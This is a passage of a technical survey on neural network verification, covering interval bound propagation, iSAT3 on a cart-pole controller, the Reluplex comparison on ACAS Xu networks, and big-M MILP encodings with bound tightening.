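Interval propagation finds the upper limit of a weighted sum z by setting every input with a positive weight to its maximum and every input with a negative weight to its minimum. It does the reverse for the lower limit. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) write this rule in matrix form in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. If r holds half the width of each input range, then |W|r holds half the width of each weighted sum's range, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLUs and sigmoids never decrease as z rises, so applying the function to both ends of z's range gives the range of the output, which the next layer uses as an input range.

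Suppose a network has 50 inputs between 0 and 1 and 50 ReLUs per layer, without biases. Every neuron multiplies half of its inputs by 0.2 and the other half by −0.2. In the first layer, the sum is largest when the 25 positively weighted inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives 25 × 0.2 = 5. The smallest sum is −5, so the sum z lies in [−5, 5] and the output in [0, 5]. In the second layer, the inputs can be as large as 5, so the same calculation gives an output range of [0, 25]. Each further layer multiplies the upper limit by five, and after six layers the range is [0, 15,625].

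The true range can be much smaller. If every neuron gives its positive weights to the same 25 inputs, all 50 neurons in the first layer output the same number, a. Each neuron in the second layer then computes 5a − 5a = 0, and the network outputs 0 whatever the input. To reach the second layer's calculated limit of 25, half of the first layer's neurons would have to output 5 while the other half output 0, which is impossible because their outputs are always equal. Interval propagation doesn't detect this because it records only a range for each neuron and treats the ranges as independent.

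*Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect with two expressions, A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z all lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts A in [−2, 4] and B in [−3, 5], and therefore their sum in [−5, 9]. But x and y cancel in the sum, which leaves 2 + z, so the true range is [1, 3].

They also prove that the growth occurs without contrived weights. Their theorem covers random orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect the input without stretching it, with no activation functions. One such layer with n neurons widens the ranges by a factor of about √(2n/π). The best possible ranges stay that wide however many layers follow, but interval propagation multiplies by the factor again at every layer. With 50 neurons the factor is about 5.6, so after six layers the computed ranges are roughly 5,700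 times too wide.

Mao and colleagues attribute the error to interval propagation taking absolute values at each layer, before terms of opposite sign can cancel. For a network of purely linear layers, multiplying the weight matrices before taking absolute values allows this cancellation and gives the tightest ranges. With two layers, the two methods agree only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If no weight is zero and each layer has 50 neurons, this condition lets the designer choose at most 99 of the 2,500 signs in the combined matrix freely, and those determine the rest. Training a network on its interval bounds brings the computed ranges much closer to the tightest ones, but makes the network less accurate.

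Krukowski and colleagues recommend a more careful way to propagate ranges, called affine arithmetic, which stores each value as a linear expression in the inputs instead of a range. In their example, it would add A and B symbolically and find 2 + z. The method is exact for linear layers, but it adds a new variable for the approximation error at each unstable ReLU, so the expressions get longer as the computation proceeds.

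### Why general solvers tighten bounds sparingly

A solver can also tighten bounds by considering many constraints at once. The most thorough method, optimisation-based bound tightening, minimises and then maximises each variable over the LP relaxation. For a network with 300 ReLUs, this means solving 600 linear programs before the search starts. *Multi-Row Presolve Reductions in Mixed Integer Programming* (Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues, 2014) explains how Gurobi handles the trade-off between speed and tightness. Bounds derived from one constraint at a time are very quick to compute but may be loose, while bounds from the full relaxation usually take too long. Gurobi therefore solves these linear programs only for selected variables, and only when the effort seems worthwhile.

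That policy is sensible for a solver that must handle planning, scheduling and other kinds of problems, but a tool that handles only networks can choose differently. The verifier in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* starts from interval arithmetic and then solves both linear programs for every node.

Interval propagation is usually much faster than solving a linear program, but not always. A single forward pass through a network updates each neuron's limits once. A solver also works backwards, from limits on the output towards the inputs, and each new limit may lead to others, so the process can go on forever. *On feasibility based bounds tightening* (Belotti, Cafieri and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two equations, x2 = a·x1 and x1 = a·x2, where a > 1 and both variables start between 0 and 1. The only solution is x1 = x2 = 0. With a = 2, the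 first equation lowers the upper limit on x1 to 1/2, and the second then lowers the upper limit on x2 to 1/4. The limits keep shrinking but never reach 0, whereas solving a linear program would give the answer at once.

Solvers therefore stop when progress is slow, which can leave the ranges very loose. If a is 1.01 in the same example, each equation tightens a range by only about 1%. A solver that ignored improvements of less than 5% would leave both variables at [0, 1].

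Bordeaux, Hamadi and Vardi (2007), in *An Analysis of Slow Convergence in Interval Propagation*, describe a 5% cut-off of this kind as a pragmatic fix, but note that it shifts work onto branching. Their experiments show why a solver needs some cut-off. On software-verification problems with integer variables, one propagation step took up to 37 hours, and a solver is supposed to repeat that step at every node of its search.

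For integers, a much better algorithm is unlikely. In *The Complexity of Integer Bound Propagation*, Bordeaux, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) prove that deciding whether propagation ends with any values left is NP-complete, even when each constraint is a linear inequality in two variables. Real-valued linear constraints are easier because, as Belotti and colleagues show, one linear program can compute the ranges that propagation would eventually approach. The cart-pole formulas are also real-valued, but they contain sines, cosines and exponentials, so this method doesn't apply to them directly.

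### How iSAT3 works

Scheibler (2016), in *iSAT3 Manual*, describes iSAT3 and HySAT, the solver that Pulina and Tacchella used, as implementations of the same algorithm. It accepts exponentials, so a sigmoid can go in as it stands. There is no separate theory solver. iSAT3 stores an interval for every variable and narrows the intervals as part of the SAT search:

1. **Decomposition.** The solver breaks each formula into primitive constraints with one operation each, and adds an auxiliary variable for every intermediate result. A sigmoid neuron h = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), for example, can become p = −z, q = eᵖ, r = 1 + q and h·r = 1.
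2. **Propagation.** Each primitive constraint narrows the ranges of its variables in every direction. Take h = x + y, with h in [1, 9], x in [1, 3] and y in [4, 10]. The sum is at least 5, so h shrinks to [5, 9]. Since h is at most 9 and x is at least 1, y shrinks to [4, 8].
3. **Decision.** When propagation stalls, the solver first tries out bounds that already occur in the formula. After that it splits a variable's interval and explores one part.
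4. **Conflict.** If a range becomes empty, the solver learns a clause that rules out the combination of bounds responsible, then backtracks.

iSAT3 rounds every interval outwards, so it never loses a solution to rounding, and an "unsatisfiable" result is a proof that no solution exists. It is not a complete verifier, however, because it may return a "candidate solution" once the intervals are too small to split further. This is a small box in which each primitive constraint can hold individually, but perhaps not all of them together.

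### The pole and the physics

The network in the 2015 study controls a cart on a rail with a pole loosely attached on top. The pole starts almost upright, and the cart has to move to a certain part of the rail without letting the pole fall. The network takes four inputs (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and outputs the force to apply. It has two hidden layers of sigmoid neurons. Scheibler and colleagues don't state its size, but Ehlers puts it at 26 nodes.

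Whether the pole stays up depends on the physics as well as the network, so the query has to include both. Scheibler and colleagues used bounded model checking, which copies the whole system once for each time step and links the copies in a chain. The solver then checks which states the system can reach within a fixed number of steps. Each step in their experiments lasted 20 milliseconds.

iSAT3 accepts neither differential equations nor loops. The program used to train the network already approximated the equations of motion with a Runge-Kutta method, which advances the state in small increments and evaluates the accelerations several times in each. It divided every 20-millisecond step into ten increments with four evaluations apiece. Scheibler and colleagues wrote out all ten rounds of this loop as constraints, which came to more than 400 before iSAT3 had decomposed any of them. The network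 occurs once in each time step, while the formulas for the accelerations, with their sines and cosines, occur 40 times.

### Discarded bounds and a badly ordered queue

The translation was straightforward, but iSAT3 performed poorly on the result. Scheibler and colleagues blamed this mainly on two features of its propagation.

One is a minimum-progress rule like the 5% cut-off. If a new bound improves on the old one by too little, iSAT3 discards it to avoid endless propagation. Every later calculation then uses the coarser range, and the solver has to make extra decisions to recover the lost precision. This can happen many times in a chain of hundreds of intermediate variables. Relaxing the rule to keep the small improvements would add millions of literals to the SAT search, because iSAT3 represents every bound as a literal.

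The other is the order of the work. iSAT3 puts each variable whose range has changed into a queue, and later re-examines every constraint that contains it. Scheibler and colleagues illustrate the trouble with two constraints, h1 = x + h2 and h2 = x². Suppose x has just narrowed from [0, 10] to [0, 2], while h2 is still at [0, 100] and h1 at [0, 110]:

- The solver examines the sum first and lowers the limit on h1 to 102.
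- It examines the square and lowers the limit on h2 to 4.
- It takes h1 from the queue and updates everything that depends on it, using the limit of 102.
- It takes h2 from the queue, returns to the sum and finds that h1 is at most 6. All the updates that used 102 are now out of date, so it has to do them again.

If the solver had dealt with h2 first, one update of h1 would have been enough. The waste grows when such pairs form a chain, with each h1 serving as the next pair's x. A change can pass through each pair in one step or two, so it can reach the end of ten pairs after 10 to 20 steps, and the last variable may need eleven updates instead of one. The cart-pole formulas contained hundreds of constraints with this kind of structure. Sorting them from inputs to outputs wouldn't be enough, because iSAT3 also propagates backwards.

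Only the force and the four values that describe the cart and pole matter to the search at each time step. Scheibler and colleagues therefore hid the intermediate results by adding five functions to iSAT3, one to compute each value directly. The solver could then propagate ranges through the whole network, or through all ten Runge-Kutta increments, without creating an auxiliary variable for every operation.

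### From three steps to five hundred

In the comparison, both versions had limits of 900 seconds and 8,000 MB of memory per query. The simple property concerns which states the system can reach from a given range of starting states, so most of the reasoning goes from inputs to outputs. The complex property concerns whether the system can reach a particular set of states, which requires many deductions from outputs back to inputs.

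| Property and steps | Time simulated | Plain encoding | Variables in solver | Dedicated functions | Variables in solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 1 | 0.02 s | 2.07 s | 46,907 | 0.34 s | 145 |
| Simple, 2 | 0.04 s | 95 s | 116,497 | 0.36 s | 253 |
| Simple, 3 | 0.06 s | 660 s | 187,804 | 0.40 s | 361 |
| Simple, 4 | 0.08 s | timeout | 258,198 | 0.43 s | 469 |
| Simple, 10 | 0.2 s | out of memory | 16.7 million | 0.70 s | 1,417 |
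| Simple, 500 | 10 s | out of memory | 16.7 million | 75 s | 69,037 |
| Complex, 2 | 0.04 s | 78 s | 107,691 | 0.48 s | 330 |
| Complex, 3 | 0.06 s | timeout | 193,361 | 0.98 s | 477 |
| Complex, 10 | 0.2 s | timeout | 725,342 | 1.74 s | 1,434 |

With the plain encoding, iSAT3 took 11 minutes to check 0.06 seconds of balancing. The dedicated functions made the same query about 1,650 times faster. Each extra step added about 70,000 variables with the plain encoding, most of them presumably literals for newly deduced bounds, but only 108 with the dedicated functions.

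The ranges still widened with the dedicated functions. Outward rounding makes every interval slightly too wide, and later operations can magnify the error. If the error only doubled at each step, it would use up the 53 bits of a standard floating-point number after 53 steps. Scheibler and colleagues switched to higher-precision arithmetic for the longer simple queries, using 1,024 bits for the 500-step query. Higher precision reduces rounding errors, but it can't correct the overestimates that come from treating shared inputs as independent.

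The 500-step result applies only to the simple property, and the longest complex query had ten steps, or a fifth of a second. Scheibler and colleagues conclude that even with the speed-up, iSAT3 could handle only very basic safety properties and rather short horizons. Part of the reason is that a sigmoid network's nested exponentials make it difficult to deduce anything about the inputs from a given output, and faster propagation doesn't change that. A bounded query also doesn't cover what happens after its last step, and the researchers suggest Lyapunov's stability theory as a possible alternative.

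### No phases to choose

The plain encoding failed in this study because propagation through thousands of auxiliary variables was slow and imprecise, and iSAT3 improved enormously once those variables were removed. ReLU networks, by contrast, are hard for DPLL(T) solvers because of the many activation patterns to enumerate. A sigmoid entered as a formula has no phases, so the network adds no disjunctions and has no such patterns. iSAT3 does branch, but on intervals, so better case splitting on activations would have made no difference.

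The two faults also don't explain why simplex-based SMT solvers time out on ReLU networks, since simplex doesn't depend on this kind of queue. The two settings share only the widening of ranges, which matters for ReLU networks because their big-M constants often come from interval propagation.

The friction between the cart and the rail depends on the sign of the cart's velocity, so the physics contains a case distinction, although the network doesn't. The physics may also account for much of the difficulty, because each step evaluates the accelerations 40 times and the network once. Scheibler and colleagues replaced the physics and the network together, so their results don't show how iSAT3 would have done on the network alone. For the same reason, the results don't separate the effect of the discarded bounds from that of the queue.

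### A built-in sigmoid

A later experiment tested networks without any physics attached. Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, compared three ways of giving sigmoids to iSAT, which uses the same algorithm as iSAT3:

- The compositional encoding builds the sigmoid from existing operations, as 1 = h·(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
- The dedicated encoding uses a new propagator, a routine for narrowing ranges, that treats the sigmoid as a single operation. Because the function always rises, the ends of z's range give the range of h, and the inverse function gives the range of z from that of h.
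- The approximating encoding encloses the curve in boxes of width 0.5, much like Pulina and Tacchella's rectangles, with 34 pieces per neuron.

They trained 16 networks to decide whether a train should brake, given its speed, its position and the position of the train ahead. The networks had two to five hidden layers and between 24 and 500 neurons. With four queries for each network and a limit of four hours per query, the results were:

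| Encoding | Runs finished, out of 64 | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 36 | 4.9 days |
| Compositional | 32 | 5.7 days |
| Approximating | 26 | 7.1 days |

All three encodings ran on the same solver and networks, so the comparison is direct evidence that cutting a sigmoid into boxes can make a query harder. In one of the four scenarios, the solver proved the property for two of the networks with the two exact encodings, but for none with the approximating one. Grundt and colleagues suspect the extra "or"s are the cause but didn't test this.

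The new propagator made less difference in two other tests. Grundt and colleagues tried to prove that each train network always advises braking when the trains are closer than the safety distance. The dedicated encoding proved this for six of the 16 networks and the compositional one for two. The researchers also trained two networks, with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons, to recognise handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel to change by 1% of its range. Each query compared the correct digit with one other digit. The dedicated encoding produced proofs for 119 of the 360 queries and the compositional one for 118. All the other queries timed out.

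This gain is much smaller than in the cart-pole study, probably because the new propagator replaces only the sigmoid, while Scheibler and colleagues' functions replaced the weighted sums as well. In the compositional encoding, z occurs only once per sigmoid, so propagating through the separate operations gives the same range as the propagator, apart from rounding and discarded bounds. The propagator does save a few steps per neuron, but each weighted sum in the first layer of the digit networks has 784 terms, so the sigmoid is a tiny part of the work.

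Grundt and colleagues found that iSAT handled sums poorly. When they used it to find values for an average of n variables, preprocessing time grew exponentially with n. iSAT tended to add the terms one after another, which produces a deep, unbalanced formula. They changed it to add the terms in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on, which reduces the depth for 1,024 terms from 1,023 additions to 10. Both preprocessing and search became faster. They leave the reason for the faster search to future work, but in a shallower formula, a change in one input passes through fewer intermediate variables. Even with this change, iSAT ran out of memory on sums of more than 4,096 terms.

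## The 2017 comparison on aircraft collision-avoidance networks

When Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex in 2017, they compared it with four SMT solvers and the MILP solver Gurobi on networks meant for a real aircraft collision-avoidance system. These networks use ReLUs, so the solvers received exact encodings, and the formulas contained no physics. The comparison therefore tests general-purpose solvers on neural networks more directly than the cart-pole study does.

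### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers calculated a score for each advisory in many situations and stored the scores in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a thinned-out version, with 120 million situations and five scores for each, needed over 2 GB, while older aircraft computers would need a version under 120 MB.

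A neural network trained to reproduce the table took only 2.4 MB, but it ran 50 times slower than looking up a score. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the table by the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), and trained a small network on each of the 45 parts. Kuper and colleagues note that the developers divided the table because of hardware limits, but that this also made verification easier.

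The 45 prototype networks that Katz and colleagues used each have five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs. The output with the lowest score marks the best advisory. Every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, which gives each network 13,000 weights. The networks remain a standard benchmark, and *MUC-G4* (2025) uses them.

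### Eight queries with a four-hour limit

For the comparison, Katz and colleagues arbitrarily picked two of the 45 networks and wrote eight queries. Each query tested whether a particular output could be at least some constant c, and the answer was yes for all eight. Every solver had four hours per query.

| Solver | Arithmetic | Queries solved | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | exact | 0 of 8 | – |
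| Z3 | exact | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | exact | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | exact | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | floating-point | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | floating-point | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Yices and MathSAT solved the same two queries, and Gurobi solved those two and one more. Reluplex took 8, 2 and 7 seconds on these three. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on all three, and Yices was faster on one. But only Reluplex solved the other five queries within the four-hour limit, taking 4 to 93 seconds on each.

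Gurobi's logs showed that it solved queries quickly when it could avoid case splitting and timed out whenever it had to split. Katz and colleagues suggest that the SMT solvers struggled because they use exact arithmetic and don't support ReLUs directly.

### Repairing before splitting

Reluplex adds a new kind of basic statement, ReLU(z, h), to linear arithmetic instead of using an if-then-else. It lets h differ from max(0, z) for a while and repairs the mismatch later, just as simplex lets variables violate their bounds temporarily.

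Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a small query much like the following. In the two-neuron network with z1 = x, z2 = −x and y = h1 − h2, the goal is to find an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. Every variable starts at 0.

1. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep y = h1 − h2 true, it also raises h1 to 0.5.
2. Now h1 is 0.5 but z1 is still 0, which violates the first ReLU. Reluplex raises z1 to 0.5.
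3. Since z1 = x, x must also become 0.5, and z2 becomes −0.5.
4. The second ReLU requires h2 = max(0, −0.5) = 0, which is already its value. Every constraint holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

Reluplex never had to guess a phase. However, its repairs can repeat indefinitely, because fixing one neuron may break another. After repairing the same neuron five times, Reluplex splits on that neuron's phase.

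Reluplex also tightens bounds far more often than most simplex implementations. It tightens them for one variable after every pivot (the basic step of simplex, in which two variables swap roles) and for all the equations every few thousand pivots. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the new bounds fixed the phases of all the rest. On one of the aircraft networks, the search would then go about 30 splits deep instead of 300.

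Their first explanation therefore covers two separate advantages, postponing the splits and having better bounds. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) report in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that Reluplex uses h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u for a neuron whose phase is not yet fixed. The plain SMT encoding lacks the upper bound, h ≤ u. On the ten-block network, adding such bounds alone cut the number of lemmas from over a million to at most 27, so a solver without direct support for ReLUs could have done better than these four did.

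### How fractions grow

The exact fractions in an SMT solver can become very long during pivoting. Suppose two neurons have the equations:

p = 0.37a + 0.82b  
q = 0.59a + 0.23b

To swap p and a, simplex solves the first equation for a and puts the result into the second:

a = (100/37)p − (82/37)b  
q = (59/37)p − (3987/3700)b

After one pivot, the coefficient 23/100 has become −3987/3700, which is already in lowest terms. Another pivot combines these fractions with others, and the numerators and denominators get longer again. After k pivots, each coefficient is a ratio of two determinants, the larger of which can involve k + 1 rows of the original numbers. If the weights have five digits, 50 pivots in a dense layer can produce numbers of about 290 digits, whereas a floating-point number always takes up 64 bits.

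Program analysis rarely causes this problem, because swapping x and y in a typical inequality such as x − y ≤ 1 only gives more coefficients of 1 and −1. Monniaux stored fractions as pairs of 32-bit integers and switched to a slower format only when a number did not fit. Many verification problems never needed the slower format.

The aircraft networks have dense layers, and removing small weights wouldn't help much. Julian and colleagues could remove up to 60% of the connections in their large single network this way before its advisories changed substantially, compared with about 90% in earlier work on image networks.

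Monniaux proposed a partial remedy in 2009. The method first runs simplex in floating point to find which variables have swapped roles by the end. An exact solver then starts from that arrangement, checks it with fractions and does any remaining pivots. A rounding error can therefore slow the method down but can't make the answer wrong. On random dense systems of 100 inequalities in 50 variables, this method was faster than Yices and Z3, and in 71% of cases it needed no further pivots. This is good evidence that exact arithmetic slows SMT solvers down on dense problems, although these systems had no "or"s and didn't come from neural networks.

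Exact arithmetic is a less convincing explanation for the 2017 timeouts. Katz and colleagues say that it is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. If it were ten times slower, four hours of exact arithmetic would equal 24 minutes of floating-point work, and Reluplex never needed more than 93 seconds. The slowdown would have to be at least 155-fold to explain one of the five queries that only Reluplex solved, and over 1,500-fold to explain the other four. Very long fractions might slow the arithmetic that much, but nobody measured their length in these runs.

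Two other results in the table also count against it. Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic and still timed out on five queries. Yices solved one query in a second, while MathSAT took 34 minutes on the same query, although both used exact fractions and the same encoding. Something else, such as the choice of pivots or the order of the splits, must explain that 2,000-fold difference.

### What floating-point arithmetic gives up

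Reluplex is fast partly because it accepts rounding errors. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots, and if it exceeded 0.000001, Reluplex recalculated its equations from the original ones. Most of their experiments needed at most two such recalculations. They say this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness, so an "unsatisfiable" answer might be wrong.

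Running the solution through the network checks a "satisfiable" answer, but an "unsatisfiable" answer has no such simple check. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, efficiently found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims about a trained network.

Exact arithmetic doesn't entirely remove the problem, because the network on the aircraft also rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that floating-point results depend on the order of operations. In single precision, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. An SMT solver's exact proof applies to an ideal network with real-number arithmetic, and it carries over to the deployed network only if the property holds by a margin larger than the rounding errors. The SMT solvers' exactness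 was therefore less useful in practice than it seems.

### The encoding that Gurobi received

Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi a MILP encoding with two 0/1 variables per ReLU, one for each phase, which must add up to 1. With b for the active phase and 1 − b for the inactive one, it becomes:

```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z − M·(1 − b)
h ≤ z + M·(1 − b)
h ≤ M·b
z ≤ M·b
```

This encoding is correct if M is large enough, and the second variable probably does little harm because the solver can replace it with 1 − b. But two other choices weaken the relaxation considerably.

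One problem is the size of M, which Katz and colleagues describe as "a very large positive constant". They use the same M for every neuron instead of computing limits for each one. The relaxed upper limit on h is again (z + M)/2, which is useless when M is far above the neuron's true range.

The other is that the encoding leaves out h ≥ z. Its second line says the same thing only when b = 1. In the relaxation, the last line requires b to be at least z/M, and the second then gives:

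h ≥ z − M(1 − z/M) = 2z − M

This has no effect until z exceeds M/2. For smaller values, the only lower limit is h ≥ 0, so the relaxation lets an active neuron output zero. On a graph of h against z, the relaxation has corners at (−M, 0), (M/2, 0) and (M, M), so its area is 50% larger than that of the usual triangle with the same M.

The table below compares the encodings for a neuron whose pre-activation lies between −2 and 2.

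| Relaxation | Values of h allowed at z = 0 (true value 0) | Values of h allowed at z = 1 (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard big-M with l = −2, u = 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Reluplex with u = 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Gurobi's encoding with M = 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Gurobi's encoding with M = 1,000 | 0 to 500 | 0 to 500.5 |

As Bunel and colleagues say, Reluplex uses a looser relaxation than the triangle relaxation. In this comparison, though, its relaxation was probably tighter than Gurobi's, because Gurobi started with a very large M while Reluplex kept improving its bounds.

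A variant of the ten-block query shows the effect of omitting h ≥ z. Suppose x1 is at least 0.5 in every block, and the query is whether y can be 5 or less. With h ≥ z, each block contributes at least z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≥ 1, so y is at least 10 and the solver can refute the query with one linear program. Without h ≥ z, the relaxation allows every h, and therefore y, to be 0, so the solver has to branch. This is true even with M = 2. For example, at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0, both pre-activations are 0.5, but the relaxation still allows both outputs to be 0.

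Gurobi may have fixed some of this in presolve. If it tried both values of b for a neuron, it would find that h ≥ z holds either way and could add the inequality. It could also replace M with bounds from interval propagation, though these get looser over six layers. The published results don't show how much of this Gurobi did.

Within months, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) criticised the Gurobi baseline in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. They noted that Katz and colleagues do not mention optimising it, and reported that their own encoding handled more than 500 ReLUs "with ease". That encoding uses one 0/1 variable per ReLU and includes the inequality h ≥ z, though it does not specify a value for its "sufficiently large" M. They emphasise the single variable, but the extra inequality is probably the more important difference.

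Lomuscio and Maganti's results don't show that Gurobi would have done well on the aircraft networks. Their network with over 500 ReLUs sorts news articles and has just one hidden layer. They fixed all but 50 of its 1,000 inputs and looked for an output they already knew was possible. Gurobi took 40 seconds. It took 47 seconds on the hardest query for a control network with only 232 hidden neurons. Lomuscio and Maganti couldn't test the aircraft networks because Katz and colleagues hadn't yet released them.

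A large M also casts some doubt on Gurobi's answers to the three queries it solved. Bunel and colleagues found that Gurobi sometimes returned false counterexamples on another set of networks, and they blamed the large constants in the encoding. Gurobi's three solutions may well be genuine, since Yices found two of the same queries satisfiable using exact arithmetic. But a one-second answer from an encoding with a huge M still needs to be checked by running the solution through the network, and Katz and colleagues don't mention doing this.

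### Queries with only "yes" answers

All eight queries were satisfiable, so a solver needed to find only one suitable input for each, whereas verification usually aims to prove that none exists. Tight bounds are essential for such a proof, but finding an input mainly requires a good way to guess.

DPLL(T) is poorly suited to this kind of guessing because it chooses phases first and then checks whether some input produces them. In networks of this shape, nearly every activation pattern has no input that produces it. Choosing an input first and calculating the phases from it always gives a pattern that occurs. Reluplex's repairs are closer to this, because they adjust actual values until the values are consistent.

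Satisfiable queries can be misleading, because a tool built for neural networks can fail on them just as the general-purpose solvers did. Bunel and colleagues later tested several verifiers on 188 properties of the aircraft networks, with a limit of two hours each. Planet, which Ehlers designed for ReLU networks, solved none of the satisfiable ones. It has a tighter relaxation than Reluplex, but it doesn't search for solutions until it has chosen every phase.

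Random testing, a much simpler method, might also have solved the eight queries. Julian and colleagues report 0.6 milliseconds for one run of their large network, and the small ones are about 50 times smaller. If running time falls in proportion to size, a program could try about a billion random inputs in four hours. Katz and colleagues don't give the values of c, so it is unclear how rare the suitable inputs were, but random testing would have been a useful baseline.

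Reluplex did prove properties in a separate set of experiments. For example, it showed that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, which took just under eight hours in total. For six other properties, each checked on a single network, Reluplex needed between 5 and 50 hours on five and timed out on the sixth. Under the four-hour limit from the solver comparison, it would have timed out on all six. Katz and colleagues didn't report running the other solvers on any of these properties, so there is no comparison for the harder task of proving properties.

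### Several differences at once

The three approaches differed in too many ways for the results to identify a single cause:

| | SMT solvers | Gurobi | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of a ReLU | if-then-else | big-M, without h ≥ z | its own predicate |
| Arithmetic | exact | floating-point | floating-point |
| Upper limits on hidden neurons at the start | none | M | none |
| Bound tightening during the search | limited | general-purpose | frequent, designed for ReLUs |
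| Repairs violated ReLUs | no | no | yes |

No solver in the test combined exact arithmetic with a ReLU predicate, so the two effects that Katz and colleagues offer as explanations can't be separated. Running Reluplex with exact fractions would have shown how much exact arithmetic slows it down, and switching off its bound tightening would have shown how much better bounds speed it up. Katz and colleagues describe bound tightening as extremely useful but give no times without it. The test used only two networks and eight queries, so even a large difference between two solvers might be partly due to luck in the order of their choices.

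Kuper and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Reluplex, concluded that there is much to gain from building special solvers for neural networks instead of treating SMT solvers as black boxes. Reluplex's results support building special solvers, since it solved queries that the other solvers couldn't. The results are weaker evidence against using existing solvers as black boxes, because the comparison tried only one encoding for each type of solver, and neither encoding included computed bounds on the hidden neurons.

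## The same solvers with better bounds

The 2017 aircraft comparison varied the encoding, the arithmetic and the search method at once. Experiments that keep a general-purpose solver and improve only its input come closer to isolating a cause. Four groups published such experiments in 2017, and two of them extended theirs over the next two years.

### Yices and Gurobi on collision queries

In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers trained a small network to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. It has six inputs, 40 linear neurons, a layer of max-pooling units and 21 ReLUs. For each of 100 example situations, Ehlers used binary search to look for the largest input change that can't alter the prediction. The searches produced 500 queries, and Ehlers ran Yices and Gurobi on them with and without a set of extra constraints.

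The extra constraints contain the triangle for every ReLU and similar inequalities for the max-pooling units. They follow from the original constraints, so they exclude no real solution. Ehlers computed them in four steps:

1. Interval arithmetic gives a first range for every neuron.
2. These ranges determine the triangles.
3. A linear programming solver finds the smallest and largest value of every neuron that the triangles, the input region and the negated property allow.
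4. The narrower ranges give smaller triangles, and step 3 repeats until the ranges barely change.

Including the negated property in step 3 restricts the ranges to inputs that could be counterexamples. Suppose the ten-block query is whether y can reach 29. The triangles alone give an upper bound of 30, which doesn't rule this out. But any nine blocks contribute at most 27 in this relaxation, so for y to reach 29, each block must contribute at least 2, which requires its x1 to be at least 0. With x1 between 0 and 1, both pre-activations lie between −1 and 2 instead of −2 and 2, and the smaller triangles limit each block to 8/3. The total then can't exceed 26.7, so the solver refutes the query without branching.

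On the collision queries, both solvers were too slow for practical use without the extra constraints, and Gurobi was slower than Yices. With the constraints, Gurobi was slightly faster on most queries than Ehlers's own verifier, Planet. Yices also improved but stayed slower than Planet. These times include computing the constraints. Each solver had the same network and queries in both runs, so this is good evidence that missing bounds caused much of the slowness.

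It is less clear why Yices gained less. Its exact arithmetic is one possible reason. Ehlers suggests another, that Yices uses a quick method to find the inequalities that contradict each other, which may work poorly when a formula has many inequalities that don't depend on any phase. Planet does more work to keep its lemmas short. It lets each chosen phase be violated with a penalty and solves a linear program to minimize the total penalty. It then enforces the phase with the largest violation and repeats the process until the enforced phases contradict each other. Only those phases go into the lemma.

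Some queries stayed hard even with the extra constraints. Ehlers also trained a digit classifier with 48 max-pooling units and 18 ReLUs, and asked for an image whose score for "2" exceeds every other score by a given amount. Planet found an image for a difference of 20 in 4 minutes and one for 30 in 33 minutes, and it proved in 5 minutes that no image reaches 50. For a difference of 35, neither Planet nor Gurobi with the extra constraints finished in four hours. This fits the earlier point about margins, since the hardest threshold is probably the one closest to the largest difference any image can reach.

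### CPLEX with computed constants

Cheng and colleagues varied the big-M constants directly, using CPLEX, IBM's commercial MILP solver. Their digit classifiers had 576 inputs and either two or four hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Each query asked whether a small change to one image could make the network lose confidence in its answer, with a limit of one hour. CPLEX received three versions of the encoding:

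- M = 10,000 for every neuron.
- A separate M for each neuron, from interval arithmetic.
- A tighter M for each neuron, from a small MILP that covers only the few layers before it. This version also told CPLEX to branch on early layers first.

Sorting their 20 digit queries by the answer gives a clear pattern:

| Encoding | Proofs completed, out of 12 | Counterexamples found, out of 6 | Solved, of the 2 with no known answer |
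|---|---|---|---|
| M = 10,000 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| M from interval arithmetic | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| M from small MILPs, early layers first | 12 | 6 | 0 |

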